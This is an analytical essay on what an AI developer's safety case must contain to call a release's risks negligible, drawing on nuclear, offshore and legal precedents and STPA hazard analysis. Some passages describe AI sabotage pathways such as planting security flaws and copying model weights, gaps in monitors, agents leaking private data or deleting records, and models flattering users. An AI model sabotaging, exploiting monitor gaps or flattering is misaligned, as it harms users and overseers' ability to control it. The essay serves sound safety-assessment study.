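# What a developer's safety case must contain to justify a claim that risks are negligible

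## Safety cases and the duty to give reasons

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, usually before a major decision such as whether to start up a reactor or release an AI model. A reviewer then looks for faults in it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision. The practice developed in British nuclear power and spread to offshore oil, railways, defence and aviation. Since 2024 it has also been used for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, count Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers whose safety policies refer to safety cases.

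A developer may make a stronger claim than "safe enough" and call the risks of a release negligible, meaning that their probability and severity together are so small that no further action on them is necessary. Two older practices help in judging such a claim. Safety engineers have argued for decades about what a good safety case contains, often in response to flawed ones. Administrative lawyers have worked on the narrower question of when a public body's reasons for a decision are good enough to support it.

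### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a warehouse owner wants to show that a goods hoist is safe. The safety case starts with the top-level claim, the single statement that the whole case is meant to establish. The owner might claim that the hoist is safe for lifting loads of up to 500 kg, with nobody riding on it, until the next inspection in twelve months. The claim includes the use and setting because the same hoist may be dangerous under other conditions.

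The owner breaks the top-level claim into three sub-claims that are easier to check: the cable will hold 500 kg for the whole year, a brake will catch the platform if the cable breaks, and a locked gate keeps people from standing underneath. The argument connects these sub-claims to the top-level claim. A hoist hurts people by dropping things on them, and each sub-claim gives a reason why that won't happen. The evidence supports the sub-claims. For the cable, it is a test last month in which an engineer hung 750 kg from it and it held.

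That test shows the cable's strength last month, but the sub-claim covers the coming year. The safety case therefore needs a warrant, which is a stated reason why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the warrant might be that cables of this type lose at most a tenth of their strength in a year of use. A cable that holds 750 kg today would then still hold at least 675 kg when the inspector comes back.

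A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. If nobody calibrated the scale, the engineer may have hung much less than 750 kg, which puts the evidence in doubt. If the figure of one tenth comes from dry buildings and this warehouse stores salt, the test was sound but the warrant fails. If staff put 900 kg on the platform every December, the owner can prove every sub-claim and still have an unsafe hoist. Hoists can also crush hands in their gates, which none of the sub-claims covers.

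ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published for its inspectors in June 2026, uses three of these terms: claims, arguments and evidence. The warrant is part of the argument, but naming it separately is useful because writers easily leave it out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template on AI and cyber risk that claims a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. ONR does not require any particular notation, and its inspectors are to ask only whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety.

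### From nuclear sites to the North Sea

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Regulatory reform*, the consultancy Risktec links the idea to the Nuclear Installations Act of that year and says safety cases spread more widely after the chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976, which led to European law on major hazards.

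*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) describes the old system for North Sea oil as one set of rigid regulations that inspectors enforced on every installation. On 6 July 1988, a series of explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, believed that gas had leaked when night staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing, according to a House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1990).

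According to the statement on Cullen's findings in Hansard (1990) for 12 November, Department of Energy inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of the operator, Occidental. Cullen complained that the system gave too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. He proposed that the operator keep the primary responsibility and write a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review. According to Energy Voice, a trade publication, he also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to take over safety from the energy department, which had overseen both production and safety, an arrangement some people saw as a conflict of interest.

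Regulations that followed in 1992 required a safety case for each offshore installation. After 30 November 1995, it became unlawful to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf unless HSE had accepted its safety case (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

It is hard to say how much safer this made the platforms. HSE reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk", but the underlying study took its risk figures from a limited number of the safety cases, so it relied on the operators' own estimates. In a survey of 21 companies, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and most of the others gave the main credit to Cullen's report. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) finds little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although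 most practitioners think they do.

### What the nuclear regulator asks for

The ONR guide lists nine qualities of an adequate safety case and, for each, warning signs drawn from experience with poor cases.

| Quality | What ONR expects | A symptom of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A true picture of the plant, people and processes | The case does not match the facility as it stands |
| Usable | Clear language and a logical structure for everyone who needs the case | Readers cannot follow the claims and arguments |
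| Complete | All activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards | The scope omits part of the operation |
| Evidential | Verifiable evidence, with key assumptions stated | Expert judgement without enough rigour or challenge |
| Robust | Sound safety principles, such as several layers of protection | Over-reliance on probabilistic arguments |
| Integrated | Dependencies on other facilities and services | Claims about outside services without enough evidence |
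| Balanced | Strengths, weaknesses and uncertainty, openly stated | "An underlying assumption of safety" |
| Forward-thinking | Safety over the whole life of the facility | No proper account of ageing or modifications |
| Implementable | The limits, instructions and maintenance that make the claims true in practice | Requirements scattered through the text |

Balance is probably the hardest of these for an AI developer. Here, ONR expects anyone making a safety case for a novel system to use research and development to justify the claim that they understand its behaviour well enough. Reactor designers can draw on materials science and decades of operation, but the developer of a large neural network has test results and a much weaker theory of why the network produces them. ONR also wants a safety case to disclose its own weaknesses. Its previous guide, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of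 Safety Cases* (2022), suggested putting them in the summary or main conclusions, where decision-makers will see them.

### Unsafe until shown otherwise

The burden of proof falls on the author of the safety case. Buhl and colleagues state that a system counts as unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. Nuclear licences and the offshore regulations make this rule law. A licensee must produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and an oil company may not operate without an accepted case. Gaps in a case therefore count against its author. If the warehouse owner cannot say how fast the cable weakens, the reviewer does not have to prove that it is weak.

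People can follow the form of a safety case while reversing this rule. RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the original manufacturers spent four years writing the aircraft's safety case without involving the engineers at its home base. When they finished, 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or badly mitigated. He found that people wrote military safety cases at the time to argue that a platform was safe, when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. He recommended calling them "risk cases" instead.

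Feakins and colleagues see a similar weakness in much of the writing on AI safety cases. They say it treats a model as safe to deploy because the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. They object that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. The objection is fair, but it assumes that developers know which decisions in training make a model safe, as aircraft designers know what makes a wing strong. Developers do not yet know this for many of the behaviours that matter.

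Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases are still out of reach. That page dates from the early days of the field, but nothing in the 2026 survey by Feakins and colleagues suggests that this has changed. If the burden of proof is applied strictly, a developer cannot yet justify releasing any model that might do serious harm. A developer who releases one anyway is relying on something less than a complete case, and ought to say what that is.

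### Safety cases for AI

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective must state an outcome, such as that the system is safe enough. "We tested the model with the best available methods" doesn't qualify because it describes a process, and "the design follows the standard" doesn't because it describes a product. For the same reason, a safety case differs from a safety framework, which is a developer's general policy for managing risks across all its models. The case must show that a model stays below the danger thresholds in the framework and explain why a model below those thresholds is safe.

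Buhl and colleagues sketch what an early case might look like. The model has a trillion parameters and anyone with a free online account can use it, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The objective is to keep the probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause such harm. The evidence includes capability tests, reports from red-teamers (outside attackers hired to find weaknesses) and expert advice on what level of capability would be dangerous. The scope is limited by the margin left in the tests, which allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software and a set amount of further training. Once that margin is gone, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound.

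Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments available to a developer into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** they could not cause one given the measures around them, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** they could cause one, but they will not, because they reliably behave as intended.
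- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the systems to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful. The first two kinds of argument depend on what a system can do, which people can test by trying hard to make the system do it. Trustworthiness arguments depend on what a system will do, including on rare inputs that no test covered. Clymer and colleagues think that some important forms of this argument first need fundamental research advances. Lawyers use "deference" differently, to mean the weight a reviewer gives to the decision-maker's own judgement.

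### Reasons in law

A judge reviewing a decision by a public body, such as an environmental agency, knows far less about the subject than the body does, much as an outside reader of a safety case knows less than the developer. The legislature also gave the decision to the public body, not the judge. She therefore usually asks whether the body stayed within its powers, considered what it had to, and gave reasons that support its decision, rather than whether she would have decided the same way. A reasoned decision is one that the stated reasons support, and the best-known American authority on this requirement is the Supreme Court's 1983 State Farm judgment.

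Suppose an agency approves a dam because fish can climb past it by a ladder, but the only study on file tested the ladder with a different species. A judge needs no expertise in fish to see that the agency hasn't explained why the study applies to the fish at this dam. In the terms of a safety case, the agency has evidence and a claim but no warrant connecting them. The judge will normally send the decision back, and the agency may lawfully approve the same dam again if it can supply better reasons. American courts also hold an agency to the reasons it gave at the time and disregard those its lawyers think of later.

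A safety regulator examines a case more thoroughly than a judge does. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) employs technical specialists who form their own view of whether a case is adequate. The judge's method still suits readers who cannot rerun the tests, which will include most people who read an AI developer's safety case.

The comparison with a private developer is imperfect. Judges defer to an agency partly because a legislature entrusted it with the decision, but nobody gave the developer that role. The developer also profits from a favourable answer, and often both writes the safety case and makes the decision. Both differences justify reading a safety case more strictly than a court would read an agency's reasons. A more basic difference is that in most places no statute requires a developer to give reasons for releasing a model, so an outsider has nothing to enforce if the reasons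 are poor or absent. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons on public bodies either, although many statutes do. Legislatures can also make private companies justify themselves to a regulator, as Parliament did with companies like Occidental after the disaster on its Piper Alpha platform.

### An invented claim

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent model, which carries out multi-step tasks for users with tools such as a web browser and a command line. The developer expects the model to do 10 million tasks a year. It claims that the chance of the model causing a severe incident is less than 1 in 100,000 per year, and calls that risk negligible.

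No one can check the claim until "severe incident" is defined, but its strength can already be calculated. At 10 million tasks a year, 100,000 years of operation come to a trillion tasks, so the developer is claiming fewer than one severe incident per trillion tasks on average. No developer can run a trillion realistic test tasks before release, so the developer will have to rely mostly on warrants to infer the claim from the test results.

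## What "negligible" has to mean

### Five things to fix

The hypothetical developer's claim gives a probability, 1 in 100,000, and a period, one year, but not the kind of harm, its severity or who might suffer it. A reviewer cannot test the claim until the developer has specified all five. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by the British regulator HSE, defines a risk as the chance that a hazard will adversely affect someone or something of value "in a stipulated way". This stipulation is easy to omit, and Google DeepMind, for example, leaves "severe harm" undefined.

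Suppose the agent model deletes a hospital's patient records. If a severe incident is defined as ten deaths within a week, the deletion may never count, even if patients die months later because their doctors lacked the records. If it is defined as any loss above $1 million, the deletion probably counts immediately, and claiming a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year becomes much bolder.

The choice of period also matters. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is about 1 in 10,000 over ten years. A yearly average can also hide a short period of higher risk, such as the first days after a release, before staff have seen how people misuse the model. The nuclear regulator ONR tells its inspectors in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) that yearly targets can be inappropriate when a risk is higher for a short time, such as while a safety system is disconnected for maintenance.

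The same hazard can pose a tiny risk to each person exposed and a serious risk to a country, so regulators use separate criteria for individual and societal risk.

### Numbers from other industries

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out risks in the top region whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, meaning people will live with them to get some benefit, provided the risks are kept as low as reasonably practicable. The bottom region, "broadly acceptable", is the closest HSE comes to defining negligible. It holds risks of the size that people treat as trivial in daily life.

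HSE puts the upper limit of the broadly acceptable region at an individual risk of death of one in a million per year. It compares this with a background risk of death from all causes of about one in a hundred per year, averaged over a lifetime. A risk at the limit adds about one ten-thousandth to a person's existing risk.

| Risk | Upper limit, per year | Broadly acceptable below, per year |
|---|---|---|
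| Death of a worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a person off site from accidents at a nuclear site (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 | No figure |
| Accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

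Even in the bottom region, a company has to take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. "Broadly acceptable" is therefore a weaker term than "negligible", which implies that no further action is necessary. But a company whose risks are broadly acceptable can prove its case more easily. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major accidents, it may rely on codes, standards and good practice, if these are up to date and relevant. An AI developer would benefit less, because its field has few settled codes.

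An average risk can also fall in the bottom region while some people face a much higher one. Between 1994 and 1999, the average risk of death from gas in British homes and elsewhere was 1 in 1,510,000 per year. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping safety checks, which put their tenants in greater danger. It treats a hazard as insignificant only if the risk is extremely low compared with background risk and the hazard raises no wider public concern. An agent model might add almost nothing to the average person's risk but substantially increase the risk to patients in a hospital that relies on it.

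The criteria for accidents with many deaths matter more for frontier AI. HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 is the upper limit of tolerable risk, so a risk just below it is barely tolerable and far from negligible. HSE derived the figure from the level of risk that ministers judged just tolerable at Canvey Island's industrial installations after improvements. It warns that the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations.

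ONR does give a lower figure. Each of its targets has a basic safety level, which a new facility should at least meet, and a basic safety objective, where the broadly acceptable region begins. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the objective is 1 in 10 million per year. Buhl and colleagues used the same probability in their sketch of an early AI safety case, but for 1,000 or more deaths.

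ONR also specifies what its targets cover. The target covers all accidents at the site together and counts both immediate deaths and later ones from radiation. Later deaths are counted over 100 years and only in the UK population. A developer that sells a model worldwide would have to choose and defend its own equivalents. The target for individual risk off site likewise covers every facility on the site. If a company allots each facility a share of the risk, inspectors compare the sum of the shares with the target. Without a similar rule, a developer with ten models on the market could call the risk from each one negligible without assessing their combined risk.

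ONR tells inspectors not to argue over whether someone can refine a calculation to bring a risk just under a target, because a small revision does not make an unsafe plant safe. If a case only just meets a target, inspectors should treat the estimate pessimistically. Once a risk is below the objective, they may stop asking for improvements, but they still check whether the arguments are valid.

AI developers are not required to meet any of these figures, which come partly from political judgements about what risks the public would accept in return for chemicals or electricity. No legislature has made an equivalent judgement about frontier AI. But a developer who calls a risk "negligible" when ONR would call it barely tolerable should explain why.

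### Three legal standards

Courts have had to interpret similar words, usually without a number. In the Benzene case of 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a rule by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused it. OSHA's policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

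The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA first had to find a significant risk. He said this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

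The water example shows how much the unit matters. If each drink carries a one in a billion risk of death, someone who drinks five glasses a day faces a risk of about 1.8 in a million per year, which is above HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. In a country of 200 million such people, about 365 would die each year. A developer who reports risk per task can likewise make a significant yearly risk look insignificant.

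The benzene figures are just as sensitive to the unit. Industry witnesses estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA refused to rely on the estimate, citing a study of about 600 workers with higher exposures that found seven excess leukaemia deaths over 25 years. Stevens declined to say what findings would have made the risk significant, so the case doesn't set a threshold.

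In Benzene, Stevens put the burden of proof on OSHA because the proponent of a rule ordinarily carries it, and he noted that Congress had shifted it in some other laws on toxic substances. A developer who claims that a risk is negligible is the proponent of that claim and carries the burden, as anyone making a safety case does. The developer therefore can't use Benzene to argue that the risk is insignificant until somebody proves otherwise.

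In *State of New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit dealt with the opposite problem, a regulator that gave too little weight to a danger. The United States has no permanent store for spent nuclear fuel, so power plants keep it on site. The court explained that the delay in building a permanent store had led plants to enlarge their storage pools and pack the fuel more densely. New York and others challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over a 2010 update to its general findings on this storage. The court held that the NRC needed either a full environmental study or a finding of no significant impact, which is a documented conclusion that the effects are too small to require a full study.

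The NRC had considered the probability of a fire in a storage pool but had failed to examine the consequences. According to Courthouse News, the court required it to account for them unless it found that the probability was effectively zero. The court vacated the NRC's orders and sent the matter back to the agency. The NRC then did the missing analysis and produced an environmental impact statement and a new rule, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) rejected the challenges to both.

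This standard applies easily to AI. A developer who claims that a catastrophe is very unlikely must also assess how much harm it would cause, unless they can show that the probability is effectively zero. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year would be hard to describe that way if the incident might kill a million people.

The EU's Court of Justice set a stricter test in its Waddenzee judgment of 2004. The case concerned Dutch licences for mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area. The court held that EU law on natural habitats requires authorities to assess a project's effects on such a site unless objective information rules out a significant effect. They may then approve the project only if it is beyond reasonable scientific doubt that the project will not harm the site's integrity.

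The three standards differ when reputable experts disagree about whether an activity could cause serious harm. Under Stevens's opinion, OSHA could regulate the activity on cautious assumptions but would not have to. The NRC would have to study the consequences. The Dutch authorities would have to refuse the licence if the doubt was reasonable. The Dutch standard fits the word "negligible" best, because a developer who uses that word claims that nothing is left to worry about. But the Waddenzee test, like a strict burden of proof, would probably stop most frontier releases if it were applied to every claim of acceptable safety, so a developer has good reason to make a weaker claim.

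### Which risk the figure measures

A developer can get very different figures for the same system by changing what it counts. Suppose an agent model without safeguards has a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a severe incident. The developer adds monitoring that stops 99 of every 100 such incidents, which leaves a residual risk of 1 in 10,000. If nine-tenths of the model's tasks would otherwise have gone to a rival agent with the same residual risk, the release adds only 1 in 100,000 to the risk the world already faces, which would match the hypothetical developer's claim.

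All three figures are correct. The residual risk is the right figure for normal use, but it depends heavily on the monitoring. If the monitoring stops only 90 of every 100 incidents, the residual risk rises tenfold. If somebody steals the model and runs it elsewhere, the risk may return to 1 in 100 or go higher. A safety case should therefore also give the risk before safeguards. ONR does something similar when it selects faults for close analysis. It compares their unmitigated consequences with its targets, then takes the reliability of the safety measures into account at later stages.

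Marginal risk, unlike absolute risk, is only the risk that a release adds beyond what rival models already pose. A sensible argument for considering it is that if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, a developer who withholds its own protects nobody and gives up whatever good the model would do.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds given the other models available, fails as a test of whether a risk is negligible. Suppose ten developers sell equally capable models, and there is a 1 in 100 chance per year that an attacker will use one of the models to cause a disaster. Removing any one model would barely reduce that chance, because the attacker would use another. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, and the ten reports together leave out most of the 1 in 100 risk. A developer's marginal risk may also fall when its rivals become more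 careless, even if its own model has not changed. Marginal risk can help a developer decide whether to hold back when its rivals do not, but "negligible" should be reserved for absolute risk.

### "Very low but not negligible"

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model does not pose a significant risk of sabotage, and calls the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic defines sabotage as actions by the model itself, inside an organisation that has given it powerful access, that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. The definition excludes harm that people deliberately cause with the model.

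Anthropic specifies the harm fairly well. It describes eight pathways, such as planting security flaws in code or copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. None of these is itself a catastrophe, and Anthropic describes the catastrophes they might lead to only in general terms, such as mass-casualty events. It states its verdict in the introduction, the overview and the overall assessment, but never gives a probability or a time period. "Very low" could mean 1 in 1,000 per year to one reader and 1 in 10 million to another. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the first reading implies 1,000 expected deaths per year and the second implies one every ten years.

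Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for leaving out a number. Nobody has data on how often AI models sabotage companies, and a precise figure would suggest knowledge the company lacks. But an upper bound does not have to be precise. If Anthropic wrote "We believe the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per year", critics would know how much evidence they need to prove the company wrong.

The company is clearer about the other two distinctions. It assesses the model's capabilities and behaviour first, then the safeguards, and bases its verdict on both. It calls the safeguards for sabotage relatively modest. Its automatic monitors miss some internal uses and do not cover outside customers, and it did not test them end to end. Anthropic also warns that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these changed: its expectations from before training, its findings about the model's goals, its findings about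 the model's capabilities, or the safeguards.

Anthropic applies the verdict to both marginal and absolute risk. For absolute risk, it considers what the industry-wide risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. This prevents the company from looking better because its rivals are careless, but it also leaves out the danger from careless rivals, so it doesn't measure the total risk people face.

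When Anthropic calls a risk "not negligible", it concedes that further action may be worthwhile. HSE's scheme would put such a risk in the tolerable region at best, where somebody must keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. Readers can then fairly ask what benefits justify the risk, which further safeguards the company considered, and why it rejected them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has given its own verdicts on Anthropic's reports, but an outside reviewer's agreement that a risk is "very low" does not specify how low it is.

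### The invented claim in numbers

If the hypothetical developer spreads its annual limit of 10⁻⁵ evenly over 10 million tasks, the limit per task is one in a trillion (10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁻¹²). In practice, the risk will be concentrated in fewer tasks. If only ten tasks a year give the model any opportunity to cause a severe incident, the limit for each of those is one in a million. That is still far too small to measure directly, but the developer would know which tasks to study.

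The number of expected deaths is the probability of an incident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. At two severities, a probability of 1 in 100,000 gives:

- **100 deaths:** 10⁻⁵ × 100 = 0.001 expected deaths per year, or one per thousand years on average.
- **1 million deaths:** 10⁻⁵ × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths per year.

Ten expected deaths per year, spread over 8 billion people, give each person an annual risk of 1 in 800 million. This is 800 times lower than HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable individual risk, so the developer could call the risk negligible by that measure even though a single incident would kill a million people.

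At the smaller severity, a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year is exactly the basic safety level in ONR's target for accidents with 100 or more deaths. That level is the highest risk that a new nuclear site should pose. To reach the broadly acceptable region, the developer would have to show that the risk is a hundred times lower, which means fewer than one such incident per hundred trillion tasks.

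## Describing the system and finding the ways it could cause harm

The hypothetical developer's limit of 1 in 100,000 per year covers every way the agent model could cause a severe incident, including ways nobody at the company has thought of. Suppose the developer finds eight hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to harm, and shows that each carries a risk of one in a million per year. The total is 8 in a million, which leaves 2 in a million for all the hazards missing from the list. The developer can't measure the risk from these missing hazards, so it can only show that its search was likely to find whatever hazards exist.

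Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the safety frameworks of frontier developers mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but described no systematic method for finding risks. He argues that without one, a company can't be highly certain that it has found every significant risk. Developers also publish lists of risk areas. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers areas including cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Such a list identifies kinds of harm, but not how a particular product might cause them. For example, an agent that deletes a hospital's records because it misread a request may not fit any of these areas.

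### The system and its setting

Before looking for hazards, the developer has to describe the system. For the agent model, that means its version, the tools it can use, what it remembers between tasks, and the safeguards around it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that tools may change how safely a model behaves, although people often treat them as a neutral addition to its capabilities. If tools do affect safety, a developer can't assume that a model that behaved well in a chat window will behave well with a command line. The description should also give the permissions for each tool, because an agent that can read patient records poses different dangers from one that can delete them.

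The setting includes who uses the agent, what they give it access to, and who oversees it. If the developer relies on users to approve each risky action, the safety case should describe how users actually respond to approval requests, which may differ from what the manual tells them to do. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that people who get too many requests become used to them, and that many programmers let coding agents act with little oversight.

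The safety case should also specify who can stop the system and how fast. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical frontier developer oversees the coding agents its staff use. They found a named role with authority to expand a model's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. Companies may have such a role internally, but outsiders can't check. The researchers also note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may come when the agent's code is already in use.

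The developer then has to decide where the system ends. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends including the parts over which the designers have some control. The designers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind that carries the material towards a city. Similarly, an AI developer can decide whether its agent may delete hospital records that have no backups, but can't make the hospital back them up. The handbook also tells analysts to write down any losses they exclude, so that critics can dispute specific exclusions.

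### How STPA works

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards by treating safety as a problem of control. Many older methods look for parts that might fail, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended but the combination causes harm.

Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. Its user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues who were due to attend. The email reveals the reason for the change, even though nobody attacked the agent and all three tools worked.

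An analyst using STPA starts with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. For example, the user could lose their privacy, or the colleagues could not learn that the meeting has moved. The analyst then uses these losses to derive hazards, such as "the system reveals private details to someone who should not see them".

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Here, the user instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the calendar and the email service, and the calendar returns the details of events. The analyst then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command to email the colleagues, the answers might be:

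| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| The agent gives it and causes a hazard | The email mentions the medical appointment |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent announces the new time before the calendar has accepted it |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | The agent emails two of the five colleagues and stops |

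The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. The agent might mention the appointment because the calendar returned its title without marking it as private. To prevent such leaks, Doshi and colleagues propose that tools should label private data and that software outside the model should block any email containing data its recipient isn't allowed to see. They tested these rules on a simplified mathematical description of the agent. A program quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none within the limits of its search when they were applied. This is stronger evidence than model output stating that private data will be protected, but it holds only if the labels are right and the real software matches the description.

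STPA can also find hazards that no test of the model would detect. Carlucci and colleagues found that a safety team could give the command to shut down an agent too late, after the agent had done harm. The team might recognise the danger immediately but need approval from several managers, or the alert might wait in a queue. They used a related method to study how ordinary working habits can weaken safeguards. A company might switch to a more capable model while its monitoring is still adjusted to the old one. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation rather than check the code independently.

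Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of this happens at a real company, and they warn that other analysts would produce a different list from the same documents. The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is also limited. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in its services. By Google's account, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That suggests the method is worth the effort, but the pilot concerned the reliability of services, not the dangers of AI models. A developer that uses STPA can claim only that its search was orderly and that others can check it.

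### Ratings, safeguards and the hazard log

After finding the hazards, the developer rates each one by the probability and severity of the harm. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rate the hazards on their own list because they had no data on how often the relevant events occur, and thought that estimates from public documents would give a false impression of precision. That is a good reason for outsiders, but the hypothetical developer has claimed that the total risk is below 1 in 100,000 per year, so it needs at least an upper bound for each hazard.

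Multiplying probability by severity also fails for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would give an infinite risk. They turn to the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable", which helps a company decide when to stop adding safeguards but doesn't make the remaining risk negligible.

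The best safeguard removes a hazard. If the agent has no permission to delete records, it can't delete the wrong ones directly. If the developer can't remove the hazard, it can make harm less likely or less severe, for example by monitoring the agent or limiting how many records it can change in an hour. A safeguard may also cause new problems. Feakins and colleagues point out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers can reduce harmful answers but may also make the model flatter its users. Someone at the company then has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

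A hazard log records these decisions and tracks each hazard until somebody has dealt with it. An entry for the agent model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can delete patient records that have no backup |
| How it could happen | A clerk asks the agent to remove duplicates, and it misidentifies some |
| Risk before safeguards | Up to 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Safeguard | Withdraw the agent's permission to delete records |
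| Person responsible | Head of hospital products |
| Evidence needed to close the entry | A test at every hospital showing that the agent's delete commands fail |
| Status | Open: 2 of 40 hospitals still use the old permissions |

The last two rows matter most. Without them, the company might close the entry when it decides to withdraw the permission, while two hospitals are still exposed. The log also lets a reviewer see which hazards were open on the day of release. Many were still open when the manufacturers of the Nimrod finished its safety case. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep such logs because they already publish test results and system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and safeguards. But these reports mostly describe a model at one point in time, and a log is useful because staff keep updating it.

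### When nobody can list every use

A developer might object that this works for a calendar agent but not for a general-purpose model, which has too many uses to list. Doshi and colleagues partly agree, and limit their proposal to agents with a specific task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because an analyst using STPA starts from losses and hazards, not from uses. One hazard in the *STPA Handbook* is that aircraft fly too close to each other, which applies to every flight without anyone having to list the flights. Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten at this level. An AI developer could list the hazard "the agent makes an irreversible change to records that other people rely on", which covers hospitals, banks and land registries, as well as uses nobody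 has thought of yet.

Hazards can be hard to rate because the developer may not know what kind of record its agent is handling. Deleting a duplicate photograph does little harm, but deleting the record of a patient's allergies could kill the patient. The developer knows even less about harm that happens outside the system. If someone collects harmless-looking answers for months and uses them to build a weapon, the developer controls only the answers.

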